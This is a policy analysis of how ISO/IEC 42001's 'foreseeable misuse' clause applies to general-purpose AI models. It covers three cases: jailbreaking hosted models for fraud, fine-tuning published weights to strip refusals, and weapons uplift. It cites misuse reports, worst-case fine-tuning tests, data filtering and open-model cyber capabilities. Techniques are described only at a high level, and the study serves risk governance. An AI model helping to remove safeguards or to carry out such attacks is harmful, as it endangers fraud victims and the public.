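One reason for a single list is efficiency, since input validation, in which a program accepts only inputs that meet set criteria, protects against both hostile and careless users. Barrett and colleagues allow a team to treat accidents separately if it prefers, as long as it considers both. They point out that OpenAI published several categories of potential misuse when it announced its GPT-2 model in 2019. The broad usage was therefore familiar in the industry well before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. But Barrett and colleagues wrote primarily for NIST's risk framework,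 and they acknowledge that some sources define misuse more narrowly, for example by the actor's intent. Readers cannot tell from their guidance which usage the ISO committee had in mind.

A line based on motive would also be hard to apply. A worried parent and a poisoner might ask a model the same question about how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Many people fall between these two, breaking the rules deliberately without being criminals, such as a student who jailbreaks a model out of curiosity or an employee who makes a cruel joke image of a colleague. An organisation that wanted to assess only innocent misuse would have to decide which misuse counts as innocent, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives it no test for that.

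### How strong is the broad reading?

The broad reading is the stronger one. "Foreseeable misuse" almost certainly includes some deliberate conduct, because none of the four definitions requires an innocent motive and ISO 14971 expressly includes intentional misuse. The phrase probably also includes misuse by people who set out to harm others, mainly because of its ordinary meaning and the passage in B.5.5. A reasonable auditor could disagree and cite ISO/IEC 42005 in support.

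The phrase "intended users" is the most serious obstacle, although it excludes fewer people than it first appears to. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines intended users as the "groups of people or information systems for which an AI system is designed". A developer of X-ray software can identify such a group fairly precisely. A company that offers a chatbot to the general public has designed it for a group that includes fraudsters, even though it does not want them as customers, because the definition refers to groups and people with bad motives are still members of the public.

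Other categories in the draft can also cover crime. It defines an unintended use as one the system is not designed for, regardless of who the user is or how predictable the conduct is. A "restricted use" is one that laws, contracts or an organisation's policies constrain, which fits fraud well. The published standard keeps a separate section, 6.3.5, for unintended uses. A developer that followed ISO/IEC 42005 closely could therefore exclude outsiders from its section on misuse and still have to consider them elsewhere in the assessment.

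If a later edition of ISO/IEC 42001 adopted the definition from ISO/IEC 42005, the narrow reading would become more plausible, at least for systems with a well-defined group of users. Until then, a developer that relies on the narrow reading risks having to defend leaving foreseeable crime out of an assessment whose purpose includes finding harm to people and societies.

### The two readings applied to the three cases

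The fraud case is the easiest for the broad reading. A user of a hosted service jailbreaks the model to deceive people, which is deliberate misuse by any ordinary standard. A strict version of the narrow reading would exclude this because it is a crime. The definition in ISO/IEC 42005 probably would not exclude it, since the company designed the service for the public, and the fraudster is a member of the public.

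Clause 6.1.4 requires the assessment to cover the consequences of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it must cover the fraud whichever category the friendly email falls into. The developer's terms of use will usually place the email outside the intended use, because a ban on fraud is good evidence that the developer does not intend the model for fraud. Without such a ban, the email might fall within the intended use.

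The narrow and broad readings differ more sharply on malicious fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights generally expects people to adapt them, so those who fine-tune the model are intended users. If a company trains the model on its own customer correspondence and weakens the model's refusals without noticing, even the narrow reading covers this as a predictable result of ordinary use. Under the broad reading, the assessment must also consider someone who removes the refusals on purpose. Both users may run similar software on the same weights and produce similarly unsafe models, so it is hard to see why an assessment of consequences should include only one of them.

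The narrow reading has its clearest effect in the weapons case. A group that wants to make a biological weapon is not a careless customer, and its conduct is far from anything the drafters of Guide 51 had in mind. A developer could also say that it never designed the model for such people, although the model's broad public audience would again make that hard to argue. On the broad reading, the case is plainly misuse, and the only question is whether it is foreseeable.

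A risk can be foreseeable even if it is improbable. Schuett treats a risk as foreseeable if it has not yet occurred but can already be identified, and argues that a provider should find it extremely difficult to show that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable. That argument concerned a draft of the AI Act, but the structure of ISO/IEC 42001 supports a similar approach. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to determine potential consequences, while likelihood is considered separately in the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. A developer may therefore give a lower priority to an attack it considers very unlikely, but low likelihood is not a reason to leave the attack out of the impact assessment.

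### Altered copies

Open-weight release raises a harder question that neither reading answers. Suppose one person downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uploads the result. A second person, who has never dealt with the original developer, uses that version to defraud someone. The fraud is certainly misuse, but it may not be misuse of the developer's AI system.

The case against counting deliberate harm by outsiders as foreseeable misuse starts with the word "system". Draft Amendment 1 (2025) to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI concepts and terminology, defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". The model is then one component of a system that may also include an interface, filters and connections to other tools. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it supplied a component, and that whoever retrained it and put it into a product made a new system.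 Schuett reports that the Czech Presidency of the Council of the EU proposed a similar rule in 2022, under which a substantial modification, by the provider or anyone else, would end a system's life cycle and create a new system.

The argument from components goes too far. If weights were never part of the developer's system, a company whose only product was an open-weight model would have little left to assess, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not support that result. The guidance in B.6.2.5 recognises that an organisation can deploy a model separately from its software. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 allows an assessment to cover a single component and lists "model provider" among the possible roles.

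The argument that an altered model is a new system is more persuasive, but its effect is limited. Whoever made the altered copy had to download and train the original weights, and was therefore using the developer's own model. If removing the refusals was foreseeable misuse, the later fraud is one of its consequences, even if the altered copy is called a new system. The fraud may also be a consequence of the developer's decision to provide the weights. Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of consequences, so the harm can be relevant even if the developer did not provide the altered copy.

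The connection between releasing a model and later harm weakens as others change the model, and eventually it breaks. A small amount of training that removes refusals leaves most of the original model's knowledge and skill in place, so the developer can study the likely result by making the same change itself. If someone instead adds specialist data that the developer never had, merges the model with several others and builds a new tool around it, the harm may owe more to that work than to the original weights. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how much change breaks the connection. A sensible assessment would focus on what the original model contributes, including the abilities that its refusals block.

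The timing of the assessment makes the question more pressing. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 recommends that an organisation consider reassessment when the AI system itself changes, and complete it before making the change. A developer can do this for its own updates but not for changes made by outsiders, so any assessment of altered copies has to take place largely before release.

A developer that assessed only the unmodified weights would have a better argument than one that ignored malicious users altogether, because it could point to the word "system" and to the absence of any rule on modified versions. The better view is still that clause 6.1.4 covers the predictable removal of safeguards and the resulting harm. This conclusion is less secure than the broad reading of "foreseeable misuse" on which it partly depends, and it weakens as other people's changes to the model become more extensive.

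## How predictable is deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model?

If clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers deliberate harm by outsiders, a provider that leaves such harm out of its impact assessment has to argue that it could not have foreseen it. That argument is no longer credible for fraud or the retraining of published weights. Public databases hold thousands of cases, developers publish accounts of criminals they catch misusing their models, and OpenAI has tested in advance how harmful a malicious user could make one of its models. Weapons are harder to judge. Any provider can foresee that somebody will ask a model for help with one, but the evidence on how much that help would achieve is limited and mixed.

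### Misuse in the incident databases

The broadest count comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

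A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's records and the news articles they cited, and classified the harm as arising from the system's intended purpose or from misuse. Harm from errors or bias in ordinary use counted as within the purpose. An incident counted as misuse if someone had used a working system to cause harm, and the model recorded whether the person responsible was the organisation running the system, a user or a third party such as a fraudster. A human coder who checked 100 incidents agreed closely with the model on the study's main labels. Its instructions excluded judging whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

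Allmendinger and colleagues report their results by type of risk, and the category nearest to deliberate misuse is "malicious actors and misuse", which covers disinformation and mass surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and targeted manipulation. It accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents (3,828), but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match to company filings. The matched incidents all involve a company that files with the US regulator, whereas the records of 1,706 of the malicious incidents list no organisation that provided or ran the AI system, so the larger sample is the better guide to how common deliberate harm is.

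Even so, 43% is a rough measure. The category can include a surveillance system that works as its seller intended, and it leaves out some deliberate acts. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts, and the study counts this as a security vulnerability. The figure also covers every kind of AI, not just general-purpose models. The databases depend on news coverage, which misses small frauds and favours large English-speaking companies.

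The databases also cannot be used to estimate the odds that a particular user will misuse a model, because nobody counts the harmless uses. A provider can foresee the harm without those odds, since anyone who consulted the databases would find deliberate wrongdoing among the most common causes of recorded harm.

The filings are evidence of what companies expect. At the end of 2022, only one company in the study had warned investors about AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% had. Many of these warnings probably concern criminals using someone else's AI to attack the company, so not all of them are admissions about the company's own models. Alphabet came closer to such an admission in its annual report of January 2024, which warned that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization of our AI tools and systems" might harm human rights and privacy. A provider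 that has signed such a statement would find it hard to tell an auditor that it had not considered customisation by outsiders.

The lack of a warning is much weaker evidence about whether misuse was predictable. In 42% of the matched fraud incidents, the company disclosed no risk of that type before or after the incident. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or third party misused the system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies stay silent because the victims bear the losses, which rarely reach the company. The frauds were of little interest to investors, even though they were hardly surprising.

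### Accounts that developers have closed

Developers that host their models can observe misuse more directly. OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The comparison is also an admission by OpenAI that some people use ChatGPT to run scams, though the company presumably meant it as reassurance.

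Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. That autumn it described a cyber espionage campaign that the American consultancy Booz Allen, in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen works in cyber defence and has an interest in stressing the threat, but Anthropic, whose model the attackers had used, disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign itself.

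Such reports include only the misuse that a developer noticed and chose to publish, so they do not show the total amount. They also concern hosted models, but a company that only publishes weights can still read its competitors' reports, and a fraudster who has lost an account has an obvious reason to try a model that no company can monitor.

### OpenAI's test of a maliciously retrained model

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model to learn what a malicious user might achieve by doing the same. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that were as capable in biology and cybersecurity as the researchers could make them, and compares them with leading closed models and with open-weight models already published by other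 developers.

The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below "High", the level of dangerous capability in its safety framework that would have raised the most concern about a release. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to publish.

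The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. Comparing a retrained model with a fixed danger level indicates how much harm it could do. Comparing it with other open models indicates only how much the release adds to what people can already download, and that baseline rises with every release. Ten developers in a row could each truthfully report that their model added very little, even though the ten releases together considerably increased the capability available to criminals.

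OpenAI was also judging its own product. But it used what it describes as a field-leading training system, which few criminals could match, so the test was probably a fair estimate of the worst case at the time. It is less reliable as a forecast, because the weights will remain available while training methods improve, and someone may eventually train the model to be more dangerous than OpenAI could in 2025.

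The fact that OpenAI ran the test weakens a provider's claim of ignorance more than the results do. OpenAI states that "malicious parties could potentially enhance the model's harmful capabilities" and that a rigorous assessment should include a reasonable range of feasible modifications. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took the same view soon afterwards. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing of retrained versions a crucial step for open-weight releases. Every developer that has published a capable model since then has had a public warning and a published method to follow, although a small company could not repeat the test on OpenAI's scale.

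### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Further training can undo a model's refusals, so a developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data to keep the model from learning the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between UK AISI, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this approach on knowledge relevant to biological threats.

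The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training. According to UK AISI's summary, filtering was more than ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce the models' general performance. Filtering leaves an important gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. A model connected to a search engine might therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

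In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided a commercial test of the same idea in cybersecurity. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of its earlier Kimi K3, and it became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the company's announcement, that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both before release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

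Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model had to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including Moonshot's own measurement of a rival open model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
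|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at this kind of hacking than its predecessor. Both K3.1 Pro scores are for models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't measure how much of the lost skill someone could restore by retraining the released version. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments measured this for biology.

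Filtering may suit biology better than hacking. The knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen is fairly specialised, so a model without it can remain useful to almost everyone. Finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing it, so a developer cannot remove hacking ability completely without damaging a product it sells largely for programming. Moonshot also made its cuts after the model's initial training, while *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the beginning.

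Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders need good tools too. Whether or not that defence is sound, Moonshot foresaw the misuse, because it searched its training data for cyberattack material and so had already identified cyberattacks as something users might attempt. The size of the risk was less predictable, because Moonshot had not aimed to develop hacking skill, which emerged from broad training in programming. A developer could honestly say that it had not expected such a jump when it planned the model, but it could hardly claim to be unaware of the jump after running the test.

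### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

If an open model can do today what a closed model could do six months ago, its developer can look up how people misused the closed model in the meantime. In October 2026, Barry estimated this lag for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

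That summer, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a slightly shorter gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, by comparing open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The gap in overall ability may be narrower still. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the period since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

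| Estimate | Ability compared | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates are based on different tests, so the difference between the two cybersecurity figures does not mean that the gap widened between July and October. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released after Barry's estimate, so the gap may have changed since then.

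A closed model's misuse record is also more likely to understate than to exaggerate what people will try with an open model of the same ability, because downloaded copies lack some of the closed model's defences and can be cheaper to run. UK AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models, and that these models were much cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

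Simulated attacks give some idea of that ability. In one, a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran this simulation on Kimi K3 before its weights became public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to the news site TechInformed, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulations include no active defenders, so the finding does not extend to well-protected networks such as a bank's.

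Epoch AI has since tested an open model on widely used software. Programmers sometimes publish the repair for a security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

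Turning a working laboratory attack into widespread crime takes further steps. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a website that the attacker has prepared, which is one more step in a long process. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that predictions of disaster were failing. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with abilities that commentators had called catastrophic in April, and there was little public evidence of much change. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

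The two sides disagree about how much damage open models will do and how well defenders will cope, but both expect attackers to use the models. A provider could cite Lambert to support a moderate estimate of severity, but not to justify leaving cyberattacks out of its assessment.

### Weapons uplift

There is no long record of people misusing models for biological or chemical weapons, and waiting for one would be dangerous. Researchers instead test what models know, or measure how much better people perform with a model than without one.

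Tests of knowledge are cheaper, and gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's best closed model scored nearly the same on practical biology, which is some cause for concern. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But a novice may not know which question to ask, or may fail at a manual skill that text can't teach.

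Studies with human participants come closer to measuring uplift. In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. In the same year, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of safe tasks in a laboratory, modelled on work with viruses. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

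The two results are compatible, because a model may help people considerably with a written plan and much less with the physical work that follows. The laboratory trial also could not rule out a useful amount of help. Pooling the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

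Both trials used models from 2025. According to the gap estimates above, the open models of late 2026 are well ahead of those, at least in general ability. Better models might help novices more, but the novices' lack of manual skill might still limit them. Neither trial involved a determined group with some scientific training and months to spare. That case should worry a developer most, and no ethical study could fully reproduce it. The biology results provide little evidence about chemical weapons, where the materials and practical obstacles differ.

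A provider can therefore defend a wide range of conclusions about how much its model would help, but it cannot defend a claim that it failed to foresee the attempt. OpenAI tests for this danger before releasing a model, and *Deep Ignorance* builds its whole experiment around it.

### How foreseeable is each test case today?

A provider can foresee fraud on a hosted service, much as a shopkeeper can foresee shoplifting. It cannot predict which account will be used or what story the fraudster will tell, but it can describe the kind of harm in an impact assessment without naming the culprit. The model's contribution remains uncertain, since many of these frauds would take place without it and would perhaps just be less fluent or reach fewer people. That affects how serious the provider judges the risk to be.

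**Malicious fine-tuning** is close to certain once the weights of a capable and popular model are public, because people have already altered thousands of models in this way. The consequences depend on the model's abilities. A small model that can barely program loses its refusals just as easily but gives an attacker little help, whereas a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro already solves four-fifths of a demanding hacking test before anyone retrains it. A developer can estimate the result before release by retraining the model itself or, more cheaply, by examining the record of closed models with similar scores. A company that published weights in early 2023 could do neither, so failing to foresee the consequences would have been more excusable.

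**The weapons case** requires separate judgements about whether someone will try and whether they will succeed. Somebody will almost certainly ask a widely available model for help with a biological or chemical weapon, if only out of curiosity. Nobody knows whether a serious group would get far enough with that help to kill people. A provider could cite the laboratory trial to support a very low estimate, but it would still have foreseen the possibility. It would also have to revisit the estimate with each new model, because the trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

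## Once misuse is identified, what must the provider do about it?

A certified provider that has identified a misuse risk must assess it, compare the result with its own risk criteria, plan treatment where those criteria call for it, and have a manager accept the risk that remains. The provider makes most of the judgements in these steps. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to reduce any misuse risk to a set level, and no clause sets a level of risk at which the provider must withhold a model.

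Alder is an imaginary company with a certified AI management system. It offers a general-purpose model as a hosted service and is considering publishing the weights. Its impact assessment has identified two misuse risks: criminals might jailbreak the hosted service to defraud people, and a group might use the model to make a biological weapon. Alder's scores are also invented and are not estimates for any real model.

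### From the impact assessment to a score

Clause 6.1.4 requires Alder to determine the consequences of both kinds of misuse, document them and consider them in its risk assessment. It is less clear whether Alder must do anything about them at this stage. The standard defines an impact assessment as a process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts, so an auditor could argue that describing a fraud is not enough. Alder could reply that it addresses the fraud by passing the finding to the risk assessment. The guidance in B.5.2 supports Alder's reply, since it lists mitigation only as an element that an impact assessment "can include".

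In the risk assessment, Alder must determine the level of each risk. Clause 6.1.2 prescribes no scale or formula for this, and it requires Alder to assess the realistic likelihood of a risk only "where applicable". Auditors may be stricter about likelihood. Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' AI management systems, describes a likelihood assessment as a required part of the process and does not mention "where applicable".

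Alder uses the common method of rating likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (inconvenience) to 5 (many deaths), then multiplying the two. Likelihood covers the whole harmful event, not just the attempt, so for weapons Alder rates the chance that a group succeeds because of the model's help.

Repeated assessments must be able to give consistent results, so Alder needs a written definition of each point on its scales. Otherwise two teams could score the same risk quite differently. Alder must also keep records of the process and, under clause 8.2, of the results.

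### Comparison with Alder's own criteria

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that help it distinguish acceptable from non-acceptable risks, and assess and treat risks. The organisation chooses how much risk, and of what type, it is willing to pursue or retain, and a note beneath the clause refers to two other standards for help in deciding. Alder decides that it must treat any risk scoring 12 or more and may accept anything lower.

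| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Result under Alder's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud through the hosted service | 4 | 3 | 12 | Treat |
| Weapons uplift, hosted model | 1 | 5 | 5 | Accept |
| Weapons uplift, open weights | 2 | 5 | 10 | Accept |

Alder rates the weapons risk as more likely with open weights because a group could remove the model's refusals and work unobserved. This doubles the score but doesn't change the decision, because this rule requires Alder to act on a risk of many deaths only if its likelihood reaches 3.

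### Treating the fraud risk

For the fraud risk, clause 6.1.3 requires Alder to select "appropriate" treatment options and determine all the controls needed to carry them out. The clause does not list the options. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led comparison of international risk standards with AI companies' safety policies, gives several from general risk management. An organisation can eliminate the source of a risk, make it less likely or limit its consequences.

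Treatment can also mean something other than reducing harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) avoids the term because in ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, it also covers transferring or accepting a risk. Alder might therefore propose to treat the fraud risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, which would protect its money but do nothing for a defrauded pensioner. The assessment has to cover consequences for individuals, so an auditor would have good reason to doubt that insurance alone was appropriate, but clause 6.1.3 does not rule it out.

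The guidance in B.10.4 gives an example in which a supplier treats a risk from a customer's use of a system by telling the customer about it, so that the customer can deal with it. This makes sense for a hospital that buys an X-ray tool, but not in the fraud case, where the customer is the criminal.

Alder decides to strengthen the model's refusals, watch for accounts that send large numbers of similar messages, and close the fraudulent ones. It must then compare these measures with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary control. The monitoring matches A.6.2.6, and the logs it relies on match A.6.2.8. Alder also notices A.8.3, on letting outsiders report adverse impacts, so it adds a way for banks and victims to report scams.

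No control in Annex A mentions refusing requests or closing accounts. Alder has to add these measures itself, and clause 6.1.3 requires it to identify any additional controls its risk treatment needs. Without that requirement, a provider could apply all 38 controls and still have no specific safeguard against fraud.

Alder must list the controls in the statement of applicability, with its reasons for including them, and write a treatment plan. Clause 6.1.3 does not specify how far the plan must reduce the risk. Alder estimates that its measures will lower the likelihood of serious fraud from 4 to 3, leaving a residual risk of 3 × 3 = 9.

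Finally, "designated management" must approve the plan and accept the residual risk. Alder decides who that is. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the general risk management standards give top management ultimate responsibility. Clause 6.1.3 does not require top management's signature, so a product manager with the right authority could accept the risk.

### Accepting the weapons risk

Neither weapons score reaches 12, so Alder's rule does not require expert testing on biology or the removal of dangerous material from the training data. Alder need not include these measures in its statement of applicability, because Clause 6.1.3 expressly allows an organisation to justify excluding a control on the ground that its risk assessment did not show a need for it. Alder's choice of 12 as the threshold therefore determines much of what its later documents contain.

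It is unclear whether a manager must approve the weapons risk. The clause requires approval for accepting "the residual AI risks", a phrase the standard does not define. If it covers every risk that remains, a manager has to knowingly accept some chance of many deaths. But residual risk usually means the risk left after mitigation, and Alder has mitigated nothing here. On that reading, management might never individually approve the most severe risk on Alder's register. The wider reading fits the purpose of the approval better, and a careful provider would follow it.

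A note in the standard's definitions could partly close this gap. In the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, a note to the definition of the statement of applicability requires the organisation to document all identified risks and reflect them in the statement, along with the controls that address them. Alder would then have to show the weapons risk in the statement even though it had accepted that risk. But clause 6.1.3 mentions only controls and justifications, and a note to a definition is an odd place for such a duty, so Alder could dispute a nonconformity based on the note alone.

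### Reviewing the decisions

Clause 8.3 requires Alder to carry out its treatment plan and verify that it works. If serious frauds continue at the old rate, Alder must review its treatment options and update the plan. The clause sets no deadline for the treatment to succeed. Clause 8.1 also requires Alder to monitor whether its controls are effective and to "consider" corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results.

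The accepted weapons risk has no treatment plan for anyone to verify. Alder will revisit the risk when it repeats the risk assessment, either at intervals it has chosen or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Clause 8.2 does not specify whose changes count. If outsiders found a cheap way to teach Alder's published model dangerous biology, Alder would have a sensible reason to reassess the risk, but it might argue that the clause covers only its own changes.

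Suppose Alder did reassess the model and raised the likelihood from 2 to 3. The score would rise from 10 to 15, and Alder's rule would require treatment. But by then, Alder could no longer withhold the weights.

Top management must also review the management system at planned intervals. The required inputs include audit results, monitoring trends and changes in external issues, but not a list of the risks the company has accepted. New research on weapons uplift could be raised in the review as an external issue, but only if someone at Alder recognised it as relevant.

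### The same risk under a stricter rule

Birch, a second imaginary company, has the same model, evidence and scores as Alder, and it also treats every risk scoring 12 or more. Its one additional rule is to treat any severity-5 risk with a likelihood above 1. The hosted model still needs no treatment for weapons uplift, but the open release does.

Birch may not have to cancel the release. It could remove dangerous biology from the training data and retrain the model, as *Deep Ignorance* did, then publish the weights if the likelihood score fell to 1. It could also keep the model on its own servers. A manager could in principle accept the risk, since ISO 31000 counts acceptance as treatment, but that would be hard to reconcile with a rule that marks the risk as non-acceptable.

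Both companies could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 on the wording of clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.3. Each has established criteria and applied them, and each can document its reasons. Neither clause requires Birch's additional rule.

An auditor who found Alder's rule too lenient would still have some arguments. The likelihood has to be realistic, so Alder needs evidence for its score of 2. The risk assessment must align with the company's AI policy, and if Alder promised there to prevent mass-casualty misuse, a rule that accepts some chance of it would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Alder's criteria must also separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, so it could not choose to treat only risks scoring above 25, the highest possible score.

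A threshold of 12 passes that last test because it separates risks into two groups. The auditor could cite clause 6.1.2, which requires "valid" results, but that word most naturally refers to the quality of the assessment. A high tolerance for risk probably would not make a result invalid, though a poorly supported likelihood could.

Birch's rule is stricter, but its result depends on a single point of likelihood. If Birch's staff rated the likelihood for the open release 1 instead of 2, they could publish the weights without treating the risk. The evidence on weapons uplift is mixed and could support either rating.

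Multiplying the ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step on either scale represented a tenfold increase. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so it would be proportional to 10 raised to the sum of the two ratings:

- fraud: 10 to the power of 4 + 3, or 10 million units
- weapons uplift with open weights: 10 to the power of 2 + 5, also 10 million units.

Alder treats the fraud risk, which scores 12, and accepts the weapons risk, which scores 10, even though the expected harm is equal. If the last step on the severity scale were larger than tenfold, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, Alder would be accepting the larger risk and treating the smaller one. Ziosi and colleagues warn in *Open Problems* that quantitative risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

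Alder also judges each risk separately. If its open release carried six misuse risks that each scored 10, it would accept all six. Clause 6.1.3 refers to the residual risks in the plural and does not require Alder to judge whether their total is acceptable.

### The criticism that the standard sets no limit

Alder and Birch could hold the same certificate and make opposite decisions about the same weights, because a certificate attests to a process, not to a system's safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also notes this limit. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring the risks of AI systems in operation, says that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no technical classification of AI failures and no measure of a system's overall exposure to risk.

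The criticism also applies to testing. Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its system and to specify criteria for using those measures. The guidance recommends a plan to evaluate risks to people and societies. Neither requires a test of how easily users can jailbreak a model, how much it helps with weapons or what malicious fine-tuning could do to it. Alder could therefore conform without running any of these tests if it could support its scores another way.

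Control A.6.2.5 comes closest to setting a condition for stopping a release. It requires an organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". If Alder had made a biology test one of those requirements and the model failed, publishing the weights anyway would breach the control. However, the organisation writes the requirements and may have none about misuse. When a system fails its evaluation criteria, the guidance in B.6.2.4 recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage the deficiencies, including those in the intended use and the performance requirements, but it does not recommend stopping the release.

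AI companies' own safety policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, are more specific. They name dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and set thresholds at which the company must act. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. Meta's framework tied its risk thresholds directly to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Anthropic's provided for further assessment if the company could not show that a risk fell below a threshold. That rule would be useful to Alder, whose evidence does not clearly show whether the likelihood is 1 or 2.

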